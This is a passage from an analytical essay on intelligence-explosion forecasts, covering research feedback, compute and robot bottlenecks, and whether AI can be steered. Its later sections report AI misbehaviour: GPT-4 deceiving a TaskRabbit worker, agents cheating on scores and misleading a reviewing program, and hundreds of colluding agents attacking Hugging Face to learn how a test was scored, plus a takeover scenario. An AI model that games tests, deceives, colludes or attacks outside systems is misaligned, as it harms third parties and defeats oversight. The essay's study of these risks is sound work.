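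| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

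The final figure is above 1 only because of the first adjustment. Davidson and Houlden reason that a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model, and that the better model is worth as much as doubling the number of AI workers twice. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With 1.7, the final figure would have been almost exactly 1. Without any allowance for capability, it would have been about 0.6.

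They acknowledge this uncertainty by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first. That is only slightly better than even odds, and an intelligence explosion depends on this acceleration.

### How big the jump could be

Replacing human researchers with AI would cause a one-off jump in the pace of progress, whether or not progress then kept accelerating. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and have to share the same computers.

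Five AI researchers surveyed about this case gave answers that imply software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15 times. *AI 2027* estimates a fivefold speed-up from somewhat weaker AI and a 417-fold speed-up from stronger AI. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. These figures are all informed guesses, because nobody has managed such a workforce.

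How much software can still improve is even harder to estimate. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ calculations in 30 years of learning, while training the first AI able to do all AI research might take 10²⁸. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold gain. Software could also surpass the brain, which learns inefficiently in some ways. People spend only a few hours a day on focused study, much of what they learn is irrelevant to their work, and they can share their knowledge only through slow and imperfect language. Davidson and Houlden include guesses for each of these and put the total room for improvement at between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold.

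They then ran many simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of them, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, which came equally from growing compute and better software. They do not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

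In the central case, most of the extra speed comes from the one-off jump, so the result looks more like a single jump than Good's runaway. The worked example above assumed that twice the labour doubles the pace of research, but Davidson and Houlden assume that it raises the pace by only about 23%. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before, instead of 11% less. By their measure, software has recently doubled every three months, so after an eightfold speed-up the first doubling would take about 11 days. If every other quantity also takes its middle value, r falls below 1 after about seven doublings, and the pace never gets more than about a sixth faster than on the first day. Software would still double about 26 times in the first year instead of four.

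Three years of progress in one year would still be a lot. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, to ChatGPT, and this process would start from systems that already match human researchers. The simulations may overstate the jump, since weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements before full automation, but a version in which AI takes over the research gradually gave similar results. The simulations could also understate the jump, because they leave out any growth in compute after automation.

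### When experiments run short

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for the final training of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Better software would multiply the number of automated researchers without adding chips, so a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for results.

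How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily a company swaps one input for another when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. Suppose labour and compute are initially equally important, and labour then rises 900-fold while compute stays the same.

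| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 240-fold |
| 1 (the borderline case) | 30-fold |
| 0.5 (complements) | Just under twofold |

In the last case, even unlimited labour could only double the output. Davidson and Houlden use the borderline value, and their results depend heavily on it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model, which counts all research compute, indicates that labour and compute are substitutes, but their second model, which accounts for the size of the most advanced AI models at the time, indicates that they are complements. Size matters because a company with 100 times the compute, and models 100 times as large, can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

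The choice between the two models depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, raw compute is the right thing to count. If many methods fail when researchers scale them up, the right thing to count is the number of experiments near full scale.

Sceptics can point to Epoch AI's argument, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that complementary inputs are common in the rest of the economy and that this should shape expectations about AI. Epoch AI also concedes that it knows of no good estimate for AI research itself. *AI 2027* replies that very capable AI researchers would use compute better, since they could run smaller experiments, choose more promising ones and waste less on mistakes. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to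 think that such savings could continue through many doublings.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) frame the problem in terms of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to a summary of their essay, if compute accounts for about two thirds of research output, effective returns fall to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which puts r below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter at the corresponding step. The larger cut would lower their median estimate of r from 1.2 to about 0.5, and the explosion would die out.

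AI researchers seem to think that compute accounts for less than two thirds of research output. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked some of them how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, they expected to progress about 40% more slowly. If compute did account for two thirds, a simple calculation suggests that they would be nearly 80% slower. But the researchers were guessing about a situation they had never worked in. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for example by giving research teams compute budgets of random size and measuring how much they achieve.

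Training compute may also limit how much software progress can achieve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only when a company also builds bigger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and the software level A. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing until the company gets more compute. However, researchers may have found improvements for large models simply because compute was growing and they had little reason to look for other kinds.

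### While people still do some of the work

The estimates of r apply to a company that has fully automated its research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve before that point, while people still do part of the research. AI can become more efficient, so that a company can run more AI workers on the same chips, or more capable, so that it can take over tasks that only people could do before.

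If research tasks are complements, so that progress depends on all of them, efficiency alone soon stops helping. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, however many AI workers the company adds. More capable AI can raise this limit to a hundredfold by cutting the human share to 1%. The model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it may make an explosion look easier than it is.

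Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask how strong the feedback is now. They focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their models because some people use it for any contribution AI makes to its own development and others only for complete automation. Self-sustaining acceleration could happen before AI takes over all research, and complete automation wouldn't guarantee it, since ideas might get harder to find faster than AI improves.

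Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. They use 1 for the return to research, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, and find that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double the amount of research done, or add about 15% more research per point.

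The evidence on this last step is thin. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency would increase research output by only about 50%. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

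Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' tasks are only part of research, so the strength of the feedback may be well below 9%. The survey also appeared in Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it isn't quite right to combine the productivity figure with the index score.

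But their calculation probably understates the current feedback, because it averages over the whole period and the feedback has probably been getting stronger. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would amount to about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency is rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. If research inputs have also grown faster than they assume, the threshold goes back up.

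In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, calls the calibration "very loose". Cunningham and Whitfill, who work there, write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and that they don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming.

### Acceleration that stops early

A self-sustaining acceleration need not last, because AI may be very good at improving some parts of a system and poor at improving others. Suppose two processes in training a model take equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by almost half, and further progress then depends entirely on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity,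 nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to check, because the benefit may appear only after a long and expensive training run. AI might therefore get rapidly better at coding and mathematics, and even at improving algorithms, without getting much better at other work. The feedback loop needs only the abilities useful in AI research. An explosion confined to those abilities would disappoint people who expect it to cure ageing, though an advance in one area might help in others. For example, a narrow system could discover how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

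In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that each round of AI self-improvement loses something. As a company adds more AI agents and compute to a problem, more of the agents' work is repetition. He expects AI to become central to its own development and to bring changes large enough to destabilise society, but he thinks that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. He cites the same "complexity brake" that Allen and Greaves expected to slow brain science. AI researchers can't sidestep the complexity of their own systems the way they sidestepped the brain's, although AI could help them manage it.

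Money also creates a slower feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which companies spend on compute and data that make AI more capable. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it depends on how fast companies can obtain chips and power.

### What the companies report

Most of the recent evidence comes from AI companies describing their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that a system able to design and develop its own successor does not exist yet and "is not inevitable". The company also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Line count is a poor measure of research, because AI can write long programs that achieve little.

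Anthropic also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant than counting lines of code, because many sceptics expect choosing what to try next to be the hardest part of research for AI. But choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project.

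OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't usually spend scarce compute on something useless, so OpenAI evidently finds the help valuable. But the figure doesn't include the share itself, so the rise could be a major change in how OpenAI works (if it was from 0.1% to 10%, for example) or could hardly matter (if it was from 0.001% to 0.1%).

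Technical workers who answered a METR survey in early 2026 also reported gains, estimating that AI multiplied their productivity by 1.4 to 2. But in a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains, including the fourfold one at Anthropic.

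AI working by itself does well on some research tasks and poorly on others. AI companies report that their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, such as making a training program run faster, but have low success rates on complicated debugging. In a study first released in 2024, AI-generated ideas for AI research scored well against human ones when experts rated them. Another group then let AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in both its judgement and its execution. These results fit the view that AI speeds up the well-defined parts of research first.

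METR's time horizon is one of the main ways to track AI progress from outside the companies. It is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months. The acceleration is real, but AI may not have caused it, because companies were also spending far more on compute and staff during these years. The best models reached horizons of 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR regards measurements above that level as unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length. The measure therefore can't show whether progress has sped up again since then.

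The companies could supply much of the missing information without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI assistants, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. They would also like companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. An easier alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both.

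## How fast software intelligence could change the physical world

If AI research does speed itself up, the first result is better software on the same computers. The catastrophe scenario also requires the software to gain physical power over people, and the transcendence scenario requires medicines, machines and perhaps uploaded minds. Both require experiments, mines and factories, which are much harder to speed up than a program.

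### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the way economists think about labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory full of brilliant AI scientists could similarly be limited by a shortage of something other than intelligence.

Amodei lists five things that could hold AI scientists back. Experiments take time, since cells need days to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are inherently complex. Even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trial rules. Finally, physical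 laws set unbreakable limits, such as the speed of light. Amodei expects AI to loosen some of the other limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with faster tests on cells.

Even with these limits, Amodei expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, in a passage quoted by the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from major discoveries, often new tools such as gene editing, which are made about once a year. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill more than on luck or long experiments. Biologists knew about CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit any gene. Many of the discoveries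 don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. Amodei concludes that they could come at least ten times faster.

The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because biologists had noticed thousands of other curiosities by then, and we know only in hindsight that this one mattered. A smarter researcher would still have had to test many that led nowhere. Ten times as many discoveries also would not bring the first treatments ten times sooner, because each treatment needs years of trials. Companies can run many trials at once, so trials delay treatments without necessarily reducing their number. The delay is worst for ageing, because directly testing whether a drug lengthens human life takes decades. Kurzweil's hope of outrunning old age therefore depends on finding a faster measurement that reliably predicts a drug's effect on lifespan.

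A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei assumes AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for those five to ten years. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. His estimate therefore assumes no large intelligence explosion. An explosion would further reduce the time spent thinking, but the waiting would remain.

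### Software, chips and factories

AI development itself depends on the physical world for its computers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves: the software, the design of the chips, or the number of chips. The table's last column gives the paper's estimate of how far each loop could increase "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware.

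| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips and chip-making machines | Many months to make enough new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a chip factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

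These percentages apply only if AI has already automated all the work in the loop, and they do not account for regulation or war, so they are not forecasts of an explosion. Davidson and colleagues also call them very rough.

The chip technology figure comes from the industry's history, in which each doubling of research inputs came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The authors expect a lower figure in future, because AI would increase the amount of thinking but not the number of laboratories, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. For chip production, the argument is that doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, which is enough for steady exponential growth. If the robots also improve their own design, growth accelerates, unless raw materials get harder to extract at least as quickly as the design improves.

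Because the loops can work together, the authors put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three. Even if returns to software research are too low for an explosion, chips and factories could still produce a slower one. It might begin at about the pace of the early 2020s and accelerate over many years. It would be hard to hide and would involve far more countries and companies than an explosion inside one American data centre.

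### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages in which AI might expand physical production. At first, AI would direct human workers through phones and cameras. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could increase physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. These gains probably overlap, since good workers are part of what makes a firm productive. Next, robots would replace the human workers and build more robots, leading to the growth that the paper calls an industrial explosion. Eventually, very small machines might do the building.

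How fast software intelligence could change the physical world depends mainly on how long the number of robots takes to double. Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. The doublings would probably get faster as factories learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that robot numbers would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first three doublings take a year each and the doubling time halves after every three, all ten take about 5.4 years.

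They estimate the first doubling time in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value, so producing as much value as they own would take about two years. AI management might reduce this to a year or less. The second method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each, would earn back a price of $100,000 in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories, and for savings on human planning, raises the estimate to about a year. The second method is weaker because it uses today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful.

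Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this problem by using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, machinery needs steel, and a new steelworks needs machinery. The calculation looks for the fastest growth rate, g, at which an economy that reinvests everything can still supply all its own needs:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

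Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow. The doubling time is about 0.69/g. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds obstacles one at a time, as shown in the following figures for factories running around the clock.

| Added at each step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
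|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder attributes today's far slower growth to the lack of workers, without whom there is little point in building more factories. He assumes no new technology beyond full automation, so the true rate could be higher. But the table describes an economy already devoted to growth, and to match it, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output to about 17%. Starting from the present economy, Binder expects total output to double in several years and electricity generation to double in about four.

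Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because people whose tasks were automated could switch to the remaining one. This works for driving or cleaning, but less well for maintaining chip-making machines, which few people know how to do and which takes years to learn.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and his tables can't show whether it will.

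No estimate based on present technology comes close to a doubling every month. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limits on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. But animals eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't have to build chip factories. If the cost trends of other industries continued until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, the final doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend. The last of these is absurd, so the trends evidently can't hold that far.

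Energy sets a firmer limit. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy powered by them could not double faster than about every eight months. Much thinner panels, designed to last just a year, might need only days to generate the energy used to make them, but they would require types of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

### Power without robots

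An AI might not need its own robots to become dangerous if it could persuade or pay people to act for it, as presidents and company directors do. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers found that, by claiming to have poor eyesight, the model could get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The testers helped with some of the steps. But the worker had no way of knowing who the client was, and the same would be true of someone hired to mix chemicals or rent a warehouse.

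Many existing machines also accept commands over a network. The Stuxnet worm wrecked around a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in about 2010, and in 2015 hackers cut off electricity to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Both attacks required human planning but no robots.

Damaging an industrial economy is easier than keeping one running. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots would lose the people who repair power lines and replace failed chips, and would soon stop working. That is why the AI systems in *AI 2027* wait until they no longer need people before killing them. A shortage of robots therefore gives people some protection against extinction, but much less against sabotage, blackmail or a gradual loss of control. It gives none against a system whose goals don't require it to keep running.

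Hired labour does less to bring about the transcendence scenario, because people can carry out an AI's experiments, as Amodei expects them to, but can't make cells grow faster.

### Robots, chips and electricity in 2026

Companies are shipping many more humanoid robots than they were a year ago, but estimates of how many vary widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, as The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

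The first count implies that shipments are doubling about every six months, but this growth starts from almost nothing, and human workers and investors are driving it. The same firm expects shipments of about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which would mean doubling only about every 16 months. Going from 60,000 a year to a billion a year would take 14 doublings. Older kinds of factory robot are far more common than humanoids, and their most recent doubling in number took six years.

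In October 2026 Tesla started making its Optimus robot on a line designed to produce a million a year. The company has not published how many it has built, and the first ones will collect training data instead of doing productive work, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk said the line would need at least another year to reach 20,000 a week (Hu, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, 2026). He expects deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Fred Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles. Better software could solve the AI problem and perhaps some of the trouble with the hands. Durability is harder to improve quickly, since engineers have to run the machines until they break. Tesla's difficulties count against Binder's claim that hardware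 is not the bottleneck, though he also expects many robots won't need humanlike hands.

Chip factories are harder to multiply than robots. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and in late 2025 demand from data centres led to a worldwide memory shortage. That December one of the three, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers.

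The world has enough electricity for today's AI. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Delivering hundreds of megawatts to a single site is harder, because it requires power lines, transformers and permits. Local power shortages would limit an AI's experiments but would not stop it from improving software on the chips a company already owns. They matter much more to the feedback loops that depend on chip production and factories.

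### Copying a brain

Uploading a person's mind requires a great deal of physical equipment. Researchers published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. This is partly because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change as the animal learns.

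The largest complete maps of adult brains are still those of insects. In October 2024 an international team published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rules, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. This suggests that wiring alone explains a fair amount of behaviour. But feeding and grooming are largely reflexes, and an upload would also have to preserve a person's memories.

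In April 2025 another team published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The project began in 2016. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping all of it would take about twenty more doublings of the mapped volume. At one doubling a year, researchers would finish in about 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, but the map would show only how the cells of a dead brain were connected.

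The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, treats recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building a working model as separate problems. AI already helps with the mapping by tracing neurons through millions of images, and better AI could remove much of the remaining human labour, but the mapping would still require microscopes. No existing method can record every neuron in a living mouse's brain at once, let alone a person's. Very capable AI might invent one, but the method would need the same slow experiments as any other medical technology.

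### How far computers are from the limits of physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit calculation, about 240 million times as much. But each calculation erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, the chip uses about a million times the minimum energy, which matches Davidson and colleagues' estimate that chips could improve about a millionfold. They expect present methods of chip-making to achieve only about a hundredfold improvement. A computer that never erased information could in principle go below Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

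Energy sets the limit on the number of chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold if machines in space captured all of the sun's output.

A more distant limit applies to any computer. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how fast it can change from one state to another, and Lloyd counted all the energy in the kilogram's mass, using E = mc². Present AI chips perform around 10¹⁵ calculations per second, which is more than thirty orders of magnitude below the limit even if each calculation counts as thousands of Lloyd's simpler operations. A computer running at Lloyd's limit would be a ball of plasma at about a billion degrees, so engineers would run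 into other limits long before this one.

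## Whether the process can be steered or stopped

If machines need years to build up physical power, people have years to notice that something is wrong. That time is useful only if people, or AI systems working for them, can correct the problem. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that work on weaker systems to fail on the first system able to act against its developers. Optimists think alignment can improve by trial and error, with AI doing much of the work. If they are right, an intelligence explosion could also speed up alignment.

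Experiments on present AI systems can't settle whether an intelligence explosion can be steered or stopped, because none of those systems is a superintelligence. But the experiments can show whether AI is any good at alignment research, and several incidents in 2026 showed how misaligned systems behave while people can still stop them.

### AI that does alignment research

The most detailed evidence for the optimists comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the small model for about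 half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model is honest in 40% of test cases and training raises this to 70%, the method has achieved half of the possible improvement. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, so a method that achieved half of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third scored zero. Agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

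Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved all ten behaviours. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the humans closed 20%.

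This comparison favours the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour and kept the best. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. But five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the training chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. Optimists are counting on agents being able to try many methods at low cost, which doesn't require them to have better ideas than people.

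In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether each system could align its successor. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half of what one doubling of software efficiency adds.

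An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is closer to the problem people would face with superintelligence. The agents again did better than human researchers. But the laboratory version leaves out the pessimists' main worry, that the strong model might deliberately mislead its supervisor.

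### Problems without a test

All of these agents worked on problems that already had a test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to study. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. Developers who examine 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but if the model has 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times daily.

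*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on less measurable questions would contain systematic errors that nobody notices. One reason is that training rewards work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems also share data and training methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, as many as one error in ten could get past them.

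Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods reported as the best came from cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 itself judged the suspected cases, which is reasonable when the cheating is this clumsy but would be a poor arrangement if the model were trying hard to avoid detection.

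In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests using AI first for work whose results can be measured, including experiments on how to supervise AI and how to detect scheming, where a system pretends to share its developers' aims while waiting for a chance to pursue its own. Better detection would make it safer to hand over the harder research. This seems the best available plan, but it depends on the early systems either not scheming or not yet being good at it, and somebody has to judge when that stops being true.

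### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents made contact with one another during a test of hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

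The attack is better evidence for instrumental convergence than any theorem. Nobody gave the agents the goal of attacking a company. They attacked one because it seemed useful for getting a good score, and some recognised that this was outside their task. Some also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which counts against the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or gain power, and their activity died down when their runs ended. The incident does not show that they had any plan beyond the test.

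METR's findings come with several qualifications. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that, when choosing its wording, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

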